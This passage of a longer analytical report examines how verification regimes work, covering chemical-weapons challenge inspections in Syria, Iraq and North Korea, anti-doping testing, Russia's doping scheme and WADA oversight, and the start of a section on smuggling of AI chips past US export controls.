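An accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Greengarden proposes that several states make a joint request, so that Syria would have no single target for retaliation, and expects the Council to block any groundless request from Syria. Blocking a request is harder than Greengarden assumes. It counts 12 Council members that would probably have supported a challenge to Syria, one more than the 11 needed to prevent the Council from blocking it. Syria's own request would also have survived if just 11 members had declined to vote against it, and many governments prefer to stay neutral, as dozens did in the 2021 vote on Syria's rights.

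A 1998 US law allows the President to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right of refusal.

Russia has no veto in the OPCW, so its support for Syria cannot explain why nobody requested a challenge inspection. But Russia could have used its Security Council veto to protect Assad if he had turned the inspectors away or they had found a store of sarin. Greengarden also warns that a successful refusal would damage the whole system of challenge inspections. Even so, a refusal would have had some value, because it would have been a public violation that Syria could not blame on lost records.

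#### Finding nothing

An inspection that finds nothing can make a guilty state look innocent. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017, on the Council's orders rather than as challenge inspections, and the Director-General reported that the second round of samples contained no scheduled chemicals. Syria had more than five weeks' warning before the first visit because it postponed the inspectors' arrival on security grounds, and they did not see every part of the site. After the bombing, scientists from Barzah told reporters that they had been making medicines there.

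The formula for clean reports implies that one inspection that finds nothing should change an accuser's mind only slightly. Suppose a government is 90% sure that another state is cheating, and inspecting one site would expose a cheating state 30% of the time. A clean report lowers the probability of cheating only to about 86%. Greengarden makes a similar point and notes that members can make as many well-founded requests as they like. But other governments may not reason this way, especially if they want to avoid a dispute, and the accused state would certainly call the result an acquittal.

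Later evidence suggests that a single inspection could easily have found nothing. Before the discoveries of May 2026, inspectors had visited 20 locations with the new government's help, and OPCW (2026) judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of those visited in 2025. Some sites may have held weapons in 2018 that were gone by 2025, but an inspection team would have had only 84 hours at one site, with a hostile government as its host.

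#### Less confrontational options

Members can usually investigate without making a formal accusation. In Syria, the OPCW already had its Declaration Assessment Team and its Fact-Finding Mission, which was on its way to Douma when the bombing took place. Both depended on Syria's consent.

Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, argue that it is easier for states to build confidence in private than to resolve accusations in public. This may well be true of a state that has nothing to hide and wants to avoid embarrassment, but a state that is hiding weapons can use private talks to gain time.

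Members also disagree about whether they have to try these options first. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must try every form of consultation before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and Article IX supports its position. The article says that members "should, whenever possible" consult first, but that this does not affect their right to an inspection. An earlier draft said "shall", which the negotiators changed to "should".

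The risk of finding nothing and the lack of any likely penalty seem to explain why Syria was not inspected on suspicion in 2018 better than fear of exposing intelligence sources or provoking retaliation. By then an official investigation had already blamed the Syrian government for using sarin. An inspection could have located weapons, but governments that wanted to punish Assad did not need more proof.

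### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq accepted far more intrusive inspections in 1991 because it had just lost a war. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. A UN commission, UNSCOM, searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) searched for a nuclear weapons programme. Both could go to any site without a vote by member states. An embargo on Iraqi oil would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed.

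Iraq still tried to keep the inspectors out. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents. Over the following years UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty. Yet Iraq did not admit producing biological weapons until 1995, after four years of inspections. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until 2002.

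In North Korea, inspectors had a good case but no means of getting in. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples from the plant, and the mix of isotopes indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden nuclear waste sites. Waste from those sites could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

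In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its equivalent of a challenge inspection, at both sites. The United States let the agency show the photographs to its board of governors, so the need to protect intelligence did not prevent this request. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspections. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

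North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production, but inspectors would have to wait years before they could investigate its past production. The deal collapsed in 2002, and the inspectors never got to see the two sites. The demand for an inspection had at least alerted other governments to the problem, and the freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years. But the deal also showed other suspected states that they could refuse a special inspection and negotiate a reward for freezing their programmes.

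A special inspection did succeed in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request. Inspectors found that the communist government overthrown in 1989 had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. As in Syria in 2025, they were let in because the new government had no reason to protect the old one.

### Detecting cheats without exposing secrets

Even an honest state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms agreements need enough transparency to reassure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that either side becomes easier to attack. An inspector who can search every hangar for banned missiles also learns where the permitted ones are and how well they are protected. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than a state can safely allow. The two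 sides then reach no agreement, even if both would rather spend less on weapons.

Suppose, for example, that an agreement is worth 6 to a state that complies, and that inspectors must catch at least 25% of violations to deter cheating. Visits that stop at the fence catch 10% and reveal secrets worth 1 to the host. Managed access catches 30% and reveals secrets worth 4, while unrestricted access catches 60% and reveals secrets worth 12. Only managed access both deters cheating and leaves the host better off. If the host's secrets were twice as valuable, managed access would reveal secrets worth 8, more than the agreement is worth to the host, and no option would meet both conditions.

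Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein feared, correctly, that inspectors would collect information for his enemies. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes in the early 1990s, which is enough to explain why it obstructed inspectors then. But by the late 1990s it had few banned weapons left, and fear of spying helps to explain why it still kept inspectors away from some sites.

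The United States has also worried about exposing its own secrets. In 1984 it proposed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections at very short notice that no country could refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987, American officials had to consider seriously what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. By 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules, and the final convention allowed inspected countries to protect their secrets through managed access.

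### Which treaties have the strongest inspections?

At a two-day event organised by Uppsala University in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 (*Trust but Quantify*, 2026). The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access counted most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. Independent inspectors and provisions on national technical means counted less.

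| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991), US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010), its US–Russian successor | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987), US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992), observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |
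| Seabed Treaty (1971), nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill millions of people, yet the treaty that bans them has no system of inspections. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains such exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal power to insist on them. The Iran deal does not fit this explanation well, because it scored almost as high although only Iran had to open its nuclear sites. Iran accepted this in return for sanctions relief, so a state may also agree to strict inspections if others offer it enough in exchange.

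The scores measure written rules, using weights that the researchers chose, so a right that nobody has ever used can raise a treaty's score as much as one that inspectors use every month. Still, the emphasis on automatic inspections makes sense. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything, and together they carried out more than 300. These visits were routine because both sides expected them, but they covered only declared bases.

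### Can an unused right deter cheating?

Successful deterrence cannot explain the chemical convention's record on challenge inspections. If every state believed that cheating would bring inspectors to the right building, no state would cheat and there would be nothing to inspect. But members knew by 2017 that Syria had broken its promise, and they still did not request a challenge inspection.

How well challenge inspections deter cheating depends on both the chance that a member will request one and the chance that inspectors will then find something. In the earlier example, the chance of punishment had to exceed 25%. If an inspection would expose a cheat half the time and a penalty always followed, other members would have to request one in more than half of cases of cheating. No member has requested one in 29 years, so a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

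The right to demand an inspection on suspicion may still limit how much a state can gain from cheating. A government that thinks such an inspection is unlikely but possible might avoid building a large secret factory that it could not empty in five days. It could still keep a small laboratory or a few hidden munitions, but these would usually be less useful in a war.

Tucker warned that the longer the right to request a challenge inspection went unused, the more political a request would become and the more proof other members would expect. The OPCW has run trial challenge inspections, including one in the United States in 2001, to help inspectors prepare. But a trial involves no accusation, so it does little to make a real request seem normal. Two friendly governments could do more by using the procedure to settle a minor doubt, such as an unexplained shipment of chemicals. The doubt would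 have to be genuine, because Article IX forbids unfounded requests.

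## How much doping do anti-doping controls catch?

Anti-doping officials can take a sample from an athlete without accusing anyone. In 2023, laboratories analysed 288,865 samples and found prohibited substances in 0.80% of them, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Most independent estimates of the share of elite athletes who dope are between 10% and 60%. Even the 10% figure implies that a doped athlete passes the great majority of tests.

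### How the controls work

Athletes know when competitions are and can prepare for tests there, so agencies do about half of their testing outside competitions. In France, the share is 50% (AFLD, *Activity Report 2024*, 2025). The International Testing Agency, which runs programmes for more than 75 federations and event organisers, collected 54.6% of its 2024 samples outside competitions (ITA, 2025).

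Leading athletes must file their whereabouts for unannounced tests, including one hour of every day when testers can be sure to find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation, even if the athlete has never tested positive. An athlete who is doping can therefore get away with missing one or two tests, but not with avoiding testers for long. Refusing to give a sample usually brings the same ban as testing positive for a steroid, so an athlete gains much less by refusing than North Korea did in 1993.

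Under the rule of *strict liability*, athletes are responsible for any prohibited substance in their bodies, however it got there, so even someone who swallowed a contaminated supplement can be punished. The laboratory divides each sample into two bottles, and the athlete can ask for a test of the second. After that, the argument is usually about the length of the ban. Some positive results lead to no penalty because the athlete has medical permission to use the substance. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 60% of positives end in a sanctioned violation.

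#### Stored samples

Agencies can keep a sample for up to ten years and test it again when chemists have better methods. At the time of the 2012 London Olympics, testers caught about a dozen athletes at most. Retests over the following decade uncovered 73 more violations, and athletes lost 31 medals as a result.

Storing samples for later retesting raises the chance of catching athletes who dope, because they cannot know what tests will exist in ten years. (Proposals to keep records of AI training rely on the same idea.) But late punishment is weaker, since many athletes have retired and spent the prize money by the time a retest exposes them, and a ban then has little effect. Anti-doping agencies also store only selected samples. Sport Ireland put only 108 into long-term storage in 2024.

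#### The biological passport

Red blood cells carry oxygen, so endurance athletes perform better if they have more of them. Some athletes cheat by injecting EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce red cells, or by having blood transfusions. A drug test checks for the substance itself, which may be gone within days. The *athlete biological passport* tracks an athlete's blood values over months and years to look for the substance's effects.

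One of the passport's measures combines haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, with the percentage of red cells that are newly made:

score = haemoglobin (in grams per litre) − 60 × √(percentage of new cells).

The body makes fewer new red cells when it has more than it needs, so an athlete who has doped may have a lot of haemoglobin and few new cells. An athlete with 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood and 1% new cells scores 90, while one with 165 grams and 0.36% scores 129.

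Software uses the athlete's earlier results to calculate the range that should contain 99% of values if the athlete is healthy and clean. A value outside the range is not enough for a ban, because one check on each of 10,000 clean athletes would produce about 100 such values. Altitude training and illness can also change the blood. Three experts who do not know the athlete's name therefore examine the whole profile. A case can go ahead only if all three agree that doping is the likely explanation, and the athlete can then offer a different explanation.

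### How much can a positive rate tell us?

The share of positive samples understates how many dopers the system catches in a year, because testers visit many athletes more than once. The International Testing Agency took about 2.6 samples per athlete in 2024. Suppose 14% of athletes dope, which is close to the average of many surveys, and that all positive samples come from them. If 0.8% of samples are positive, each test of a doping athlete has about a 5.7% chance of catching them. If the tests are independent, 2.6 tests a year would catch about one doper in seven. Five tests a year would raise the chance of punishment above the 25% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

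This is a rough calculation. The tests are not independent, because an athlete who knows how to pass one can probably pass the next. But agencies also test athletes in risky sports more often, and choose some athletes because of tip-offs or odd blood values.

Positive rates are even less useful for comparing countries. According to *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025), laboratories found prohibited substances in 3.6% of the samples India's agency collected in 2024, but in only 0.2% of China's (43 of 24,214). Indian athletes may dope more, or India's agency may be better at choosing whom to test. A country can lower its rate by testing many athletes who have little reason to dope, and a country whose officials protect cheats may report almost no positives.

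Laboratories would also rather miss a cheat than accuse an innocent athlete, as *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) points out. This is sensible when a false alarm can end a career, but it means that the number of positive tests can't show how common doping is.

### Asking athletes in a way that protects them

In 2011, WADA asked researchers to find out how many elite athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of their survey of 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar.

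Athletes might lie if their answers could expose them, so the researchers designed the questions to prevent this. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

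The researchers could still estimate the total. About a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should say yes. If *D* is the share who doped,

share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × *D*).

For example, if 46% say yes, about 17 percentage points come from the birthday question. The other 29 come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so *D* is about 44%.

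The survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games (52.4% to 61.8%) had doped. The University of Tübingen reported that 0.5% of drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive. After allowing for various ways athletes might have ignored the survey's instructions, the researchers concluded that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and at least 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped.

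#### A second method gives lower figures

Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) challenged these results in *Hidden figures*, using a second survey that many of the same athletes in Daegu had taken. Athletes read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. The new estimates were 21.2% for the World Championships (with a confidence interval of roughly 10% to 33%) and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games (roughly 2% to 19%).

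In the second survey, each birthday statement is true half the time, so honest and careful athletes should report an average of at least two true statements even if nobody dopes. The actual averages were about 1.8 and 1.95, which would imply a negative doping rate. Some athletes must have reported too few true statements, and the estimate depends on why. Petróczi and colleagues assume that a group of athletes ignored the instructions and picked one of the safer-looking answers at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, assume that athletes also lost count while adding up the answers in their heads. On that assumption, the same data give doping rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%.

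Both explanations fit the answers about equally well, so the doping figures alone cannot show which is right. But athletes in Doha also answered the same kind of survey about vitamins and other food supplements. Petróczi and colleagues' model estimates that 8.6% of them took supplements, while the rival model estimates 55%. Other research on elite athletes suggests about 70%. The 8.6% estimate is so far below this that there is good reason to distrust the lower doping figures too.

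The higher figures could still be wrong, because athletes often misunderstand or ignore the instructions in such surveys. Sagoe and colleagues found that an average of 29% did so in the studies that measured this. Someone who answers the first survey at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. But this could not explain most of the gap. If 21.2% of athletes in Daegu had really doped, nearly 78% of them would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6%. In Doha, where the estimate was above 50%, random answers would have made it too low.

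Other errors are harder to rule out. The estimate would be too low if some dopers answered no. Faiss and colleagues mention that it could also be too high, if some athletes wrongly believed that a lawful medicine was prohibited. Petróczi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same people took both kinds of survey. The estimates were 55.4% and 12.8%, so the choice of method can make a large difference.

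Most similar surveys give lower figures. Sagoe and colleagues combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year, with a confidence interval of 8.9% to 21.1%. Many of these athletes competed at national or club level, where there is less to win, so a higher figure for a world championship could still be right.

The researchers on both sides had reasons to defend their methods. Petróczi had invented the second survey and was a co-author of the 2018 study, and several of the critics belonged to a later WADA working group. The data are now 15 years old. Ulrich and colleagues have called for a new survey at a major event, which would be cheap compared with hundreds of thousands of laboratory tests. The survey would be most useful if the researchers agreed in advance how to treat athletes who ignore the instructions.

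### Estimates from blood

Faiss and colleagues measured athletes' blood, so their results didn't depend on athletes being honest. The athletics federation took 3,683 samples in total, from all the athletes at the World Championships in Daegu in 2011 and Moscow in 2013. The researchers used seven blood values to calculate a score that tends to be higher in athletes who have manipulated their blood.

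They then compared the scores of endurance athletes with those of two simulated groups, one entirely clean and one in which everybody took small doses of EPO. If the real scores lay a fifth of the way from the clean group to the doped one, the estimated share of athletes doping would be 20%. The method does not identify which athletes doped.

| Group | Daegu, 2011 | Moscow, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All endurance athletes | 18% (14–22%) | 15% (12–19%) |
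| Women | 22% (16–28%) | 12% (9–16%) |
| Men | 15% (9–20%) | 17% (12–22%) |

These figures cover only blood doping by endurance athletes, so the figure for all doping could be higher. Sprinters and throwers have more use for steroids, which this method would miss. The estimates also depend on the simulated groups. For example, the researchers had no data on which athletes in Daegu had recently trained at altitude, so they had to assume the proportions.

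The estimates varied greatly by country. The estimate for one country, which the researchers did not name, was 89% in 2011, and for several others it was zero. But some of these teams had fewer than 20 endurance athletes, so their estimates have wide confidence intervals.

### Did the passport deter blood doping?

Athletics adopted the biological passport in 2011, so Faiss and colleagues expected less blood doping in 2013. Their estimate of the share of athletes who were blood doping fell from 18% to 15%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Estimates fell significantly in two countries, from 74% to 9% and from 89% to 25%, and rose significantly in a third.

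Another reason for caution about the 2013 figure is that the Moscow anti-doping laboratory analysed the samples. Investigators later found that the laboratory had been hiding positive tests for the Russian government. Blood scores were consistently lower in Moscow than in Daegu, and the researchers corrected for the difference. No public evidence shows that anyone altered these particular results, but the comparison would be more convincing if a laboratory with a better record had analysed the samples.

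In the early 2000s, around a tenth of cyclists' samples had an extremely high or low percentage of new red blood cells. That share fell to about 2% or 3% after cycling's federation began collecting passport data in 2008, though some of the decline came earlier, after a test for EPO came into use in 2001.

Extreme values would become rarer if riders stopped doping, but also if they learned to dope without triggering an alarm. In 2011, researchers gave small doses of EPO to ten volunteers for up to 12 weeks, and the passport software flagged none of them. The cycling data therefore show that riders changed their behaviour, but not how many gave up doping.

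Race results can help separate the two explanations, because an athlete who has stopped doping should get slower. Sergei Iljukov, a sports doctor, and colleagues found that leading Russian women ran slower at most distances from 800 to 10,000 metres after athletics adopted the passport. Many Russian runners were also banned in those years, so fear of the passport may explain only part of the change. In cycling, better bicycles, food and training make times hard to compare across decades.

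Even if athletes only adapted to the passport by taking smaller doses, it probably did some good. Smaller doses generally bring smaller gains, and are less dangerous than the doses behind the extreme blood values of the 1990s. In terms of the deterrence condition, the passport may have reduced the gain *G* more than it raised the chance *p* of being caught, which would still make racing fairer. But in December 2026 MPCC, an anti-doping group within cycling, said that doping had not disappeared from professional racing and called on the sport to "face reality", as Kinsella (2026) reports in *'Doping has not disappeared from the peloton'*.

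### From two-year to four-year bans

The length of doping bans has changed several times. In the 1990s the athletics federation banned serious offenders for four years, but it cut this to two in 1997 after courts in some countries ruled that longer bans violated athletes' right to work. The first World Anti-Doping Code made two years the normal ban for a first serious offence. Since 2015 the normal ban for intentional doping has been four years. For steroids and similar drugs, athletes who want a shorter ban have to show that they did not dope intentionally.

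A four-year ban keeps an athlete out of at least one summer Olympics and ends many careers. Yet the share of positive samples rose after bans were lengthened, from 1.11% in 2014 to 1.26% in 2015 and 1.60% in 2016. This does not show that longer bans failed, because laboratories were improving and in 2016 WADA banned meldonium, a heart drug that many eastern European athletes had been taking legally. By 2022 the share had fallen to 0.77%, but so much else had changed by then that little of the drop can be attributed to the longer bans.

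The longer ban also gives officials more to bargain with. A panel can suspend up to three-quarters of an athlete's ban in return for evidence against others, and an athlete facing four years has more reason to talk than one facing two. Athletes who admit the offence quickly can also have their ban cut by a year.

### Russia's laboratory

The controls described so far work only if the people running them want to catch cheats, and in Russia some of those people were helping the cheats.

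Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of the Russian anti-doping agency RUSADA, began writing to WADA in 2010 about officials who protected doped athletes. WADA had no power to investigate in Russia itself at the time and feared that passing the information to Russian authorities would expose him. His wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had doped, secretly recorded coaches and athletes. A WADA official eventually put the couple in touch with the German journalist Hajo Seppelt, whose documentary aired in December 2014.

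WADA then appointed a commission under its former president, Dick Pound. The commission reported in November 2015 that Russian athletics had a deeply rooted culture of cheating, and that the director of the Moscow laboratory had ordered 1,417 samples destroyed shortly before WADA inspectors arrived. The laboratory lost its accreditation, WADA declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant, and the international athletics federation suspended Russia.

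The director, Grigory Rodchenkov, fled to the United States and told the *New York Times* in May 2016 that the state had organised the cheating, including at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. In two reports that year, McLaren concluded that the laboratory had told the sports ministry about positive tests and the ministry had decided which to hide. He also concluded that Russian officials and security agents had replaced incriminating samples with clean ones in Sochi, and that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from the scheme between 2011 and 2015.

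For years, then, Russia's published test results had been very little evidence that its athletes were clean. Foreign testers could still catch Russian athletes abroad, and some did. But the full scheme became public because three people who had taken part in it or seen it up close decided to talk, not because of a test.

#### Proving a scheme and proving a case

Showing that a scheme existed was easier than showing who had taken part. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) disqualified 43 Russians from the Sochi games, and 42 of them appealed. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on 39 of the appeals. It cleared 28 athletes because the evidence against them as individuals was too weak, and reduced the penalties of the other 11. Although the court did not say that the scheme was invented, Russian officials presented the ruling as a vindication, much as governments do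 when an arms inspector finds nothing.

Laboratory records could provide the missing evidence about individuals. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data by the end of the year. Many athletes and national agencies protested that WADA was giving up its leverage too early. Russia missed the deadline and delivered the data in January 2019.

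A whistleblower had already given WADA a copy of the laboratory's database from 2015. When WADA's experts compared that copy with the data handed over later, they found that somebody had deleted or changed hundreds of suspicious results, some only weeks or days before the handover. Somebody had also planted fake messages that made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. Without the earlier copy, WADA might have accepted the altered data as genuine. As with the sarin from Khan Shaykhun, investigators detected a false account by comparing it with evidence that the government could no longer change.

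Enough of the data survived for investigators to build cases against individual athletes, and more than 200 had received penalties by 2023.

#### The penalty and the court

In December 2019 WADA barred Russia's flag, anthem and officials from the Olympics and world championships for four years. Russian athletes could compete as neutrals if they showed they had no connection with the scheme.

A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that Russia had tampered with the data but halved the penalty to two years. The judges considered WADA's penalty disproportionate and wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. They also let athletes compete without proving that they were uninvolved. The reduced penalty left the state with most of what it wanted from sport. Russians went to the Tokyo Olympics without their flag or anthem, but they competed in their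 national colours under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee and won 71 medals, 20 of them gold.

A fair argument for the court's leniency is that many Russian athletes in 2020 had been children when the scheme began, so excluding all of them would have punished people for what their government did. But a government that can falsify evidence and still send a full team has little reason to cooperate next time. The athletics federation was stricter. It kept Russia's national team out from 2015 and demanded reforms, repayment of costs and new management before ending the doping suspension in 2023.

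#### What happens to whistleblowers

The Stepanovs had to leave Russia and live at a secret address in the United States. The IOC refused to let Yuliya run as a neutral in the 2016 Olympics, partly because of her own earlier doping. Rodchenkov lives in hiding too. Anyone in a similar position today can see what happened to the three of them after they spoke out.

Insiders have exposed other schemes that tests missed. The American cyclist Lance Armstrong went through hundreds of tests and won the Tour de France seven times, but he lost the titles in 2012, mainly because former teammates testified against him. Sports bodies now make it easier to report doping. The International Testing Agency says tips through its confidential platform rose by 68% in 2024, though some of them may have been false. A 2020 American law named after Rodchenkov made it a crime to organise doping at major international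 events and gave whistleblowers some protection.

### Who reviews WADA?

In early January 2021, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a prohibited heart drug, at a meet in China. China's anti-doping agency concluded that the drug had got into their food in a hotel kitchen. It neither suspended the swimmers nor announced the results. WADA reviewed the file and decided not to appeal. Several of the swimmers later won medals at the Tokyo Olympics, and the public learned of the case only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

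Contamination is a plausible explanation. The amounts were tiny, the swimmers were staying at the same hotel, and some tested positive one day and negative the next. But Chinese security officials tested the kitchen weeks after the event, and nobody has explained how a heart drug got there. WADA could not send its own investigators because of the pandemic. Its lawyers advised that it would probably lose an appeal because it had no evidence for any other explanation.

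Under strict liability, athletes normally have to prove how a drug entered their bodies, and agencies suspend them while they try. The American anti-doping agency accused WADA of letting China ignore this rule. WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. In 2024 he concluded that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable, but he criticised China's agency for departing from the rules. Critics objected that WADA had chosen its own reviewer and written the questions.

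This objection would apply to almost any verification body. The OPCW's inspectors answer to a council of governments, and courts can overrule WADA when it penalises someone. But if WADA and a national agency agree to drop a case, other athletes and rival countries may never hear about it, so nobody appeals. It would help to let an outside body read closed files, and to require agencies to publish every decision to clear an athlete, without the name if necessary. The American agency's objection to the procedure was reasonable even if the swimmers were innocent.

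### Money, Russia and the new Code in 2026

The American government has responded by withholding its dues. According to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), it owes WADA $11.4 million for 2024 to 2026 and cites both the swimmers' case and WADA's earlier handling of Russia as reasons. The missing 2026 payment of nearly $4 million equals about 7% of the 2027 budget. The loss could double, because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay and could withhold its share too.

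WADA has already cut research, left jobs unfilled and postponed projects. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, reports that its risk committee now regards finances as WADA's biggest risk. A government has every right to demand better oversight, but if it can cut a verifier's budget over a decision it dislikes, it can also put pressure on the verifier when the verifier is right.

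Russia has not paid either, and blames sanctions and banking restrictions. Its agency RUSADA has been non-compliant again since 2023, because Russian law did not match the Code. In August 2026 the sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said that parliament had changed the law, that a settlement with WADA in the sports court was close and that RUSADA could be compliant again by the autumn, the Russian state news site Vesti reported. A WADA update of 6 November still listed it as non-compliant, writes Teige (2026), in *Who Checks Russia’s Skiers?*

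Russian athletes are returning to competition regardless. In July 2026, the IOC provisionally lifted its suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee, which was unrelated to doping. Global News' *Russia at the Olympics?* explains that the IOC imposed the suspension in 2023 because the committee had taken over sports bodies in occupied parts of Ukraine. Nine European Union states responded to the reinstatement by calling for funding cuts, and the IOC defended its decision, according to Lund and Grohmann (2026) in *IOC defends Russian Olympic Committee reinstatement*. Russia wants a full return this winter over the objections of a small group of countries, Mann (2026) reports in *Russia wants to return to international competition. Some countries are pushing back*. If Russia succeeds before RUSADA complies, WADA will have lost much of its leverage over the country.

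A revised World Anti-Doping Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, told Euronews that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it a month beforehand (*WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect*, 2026).

From the same date, the host country's agency may no longer plan the tests or choose which athletes to test at an Olympic Games. Bańka argued that this would protect the results from suspicion of national bias, "whether justified or not", according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). The host's agency can still help with logistics, education and police intelligence. Such a rule would have made Sochi harder to corrupt, but security agents could still have reached the samples. The first summer games under the rule will be in Los Angeles in 2028. The United States opposed the rule, according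 to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026).

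## Do export controls keep AI chips from barred buyers?

US export controls have not kept advanced AI chips out of China. Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand of them there by the end of 2025, often through companies that existed mainly to hide the real buyer. But China has only a small share of the world's AI chips, so the controls may still be slowing it down.

### What the law asks of sellers

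Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips above certain performance limits to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. It also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutes that cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019.

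A company founded last month won't be on any list of barred buyers, so sellers also have to know their customers. If a firm with a rented office and no data centre orders 1,000 servers, the seller is supposed to find out who will really use them. BIS can visit a buyer before granting a licence to see whether it is a real business, and it can make end-use checks after delivery.

Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also fine a company that broke them unknowingly about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is larger. But it is reportedly reluctant to do so, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that sellers therefore check only enough to stay out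 of legal trouble. A seller that investigates more thoroughly may lose the sale, and if it ships anyway, prosecutors can use what it learned as evidence that it acted deliberately.

### Six officers for most of Asia

Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and only two Mandarin speakers on the bureau's own staff in May 2024. They put its enforcement budget at about $55 million a year, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

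In 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide and handled nearly 40,000 licence applications. American companies exported about $2 trillion of goods that year, most of which needed no licence. Even a successful check shows only where a server was on the day of the visit. The owner can later move it to any building with enough power and cooling.

BIS officers can do least in China, where the chips end up, because Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what they can investigate there. Selling a chip that the United States has banned is also not a crime in China. BIS therefore has to catch smugglers in the United States or in the countries the chips pass through.

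### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 is higher, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

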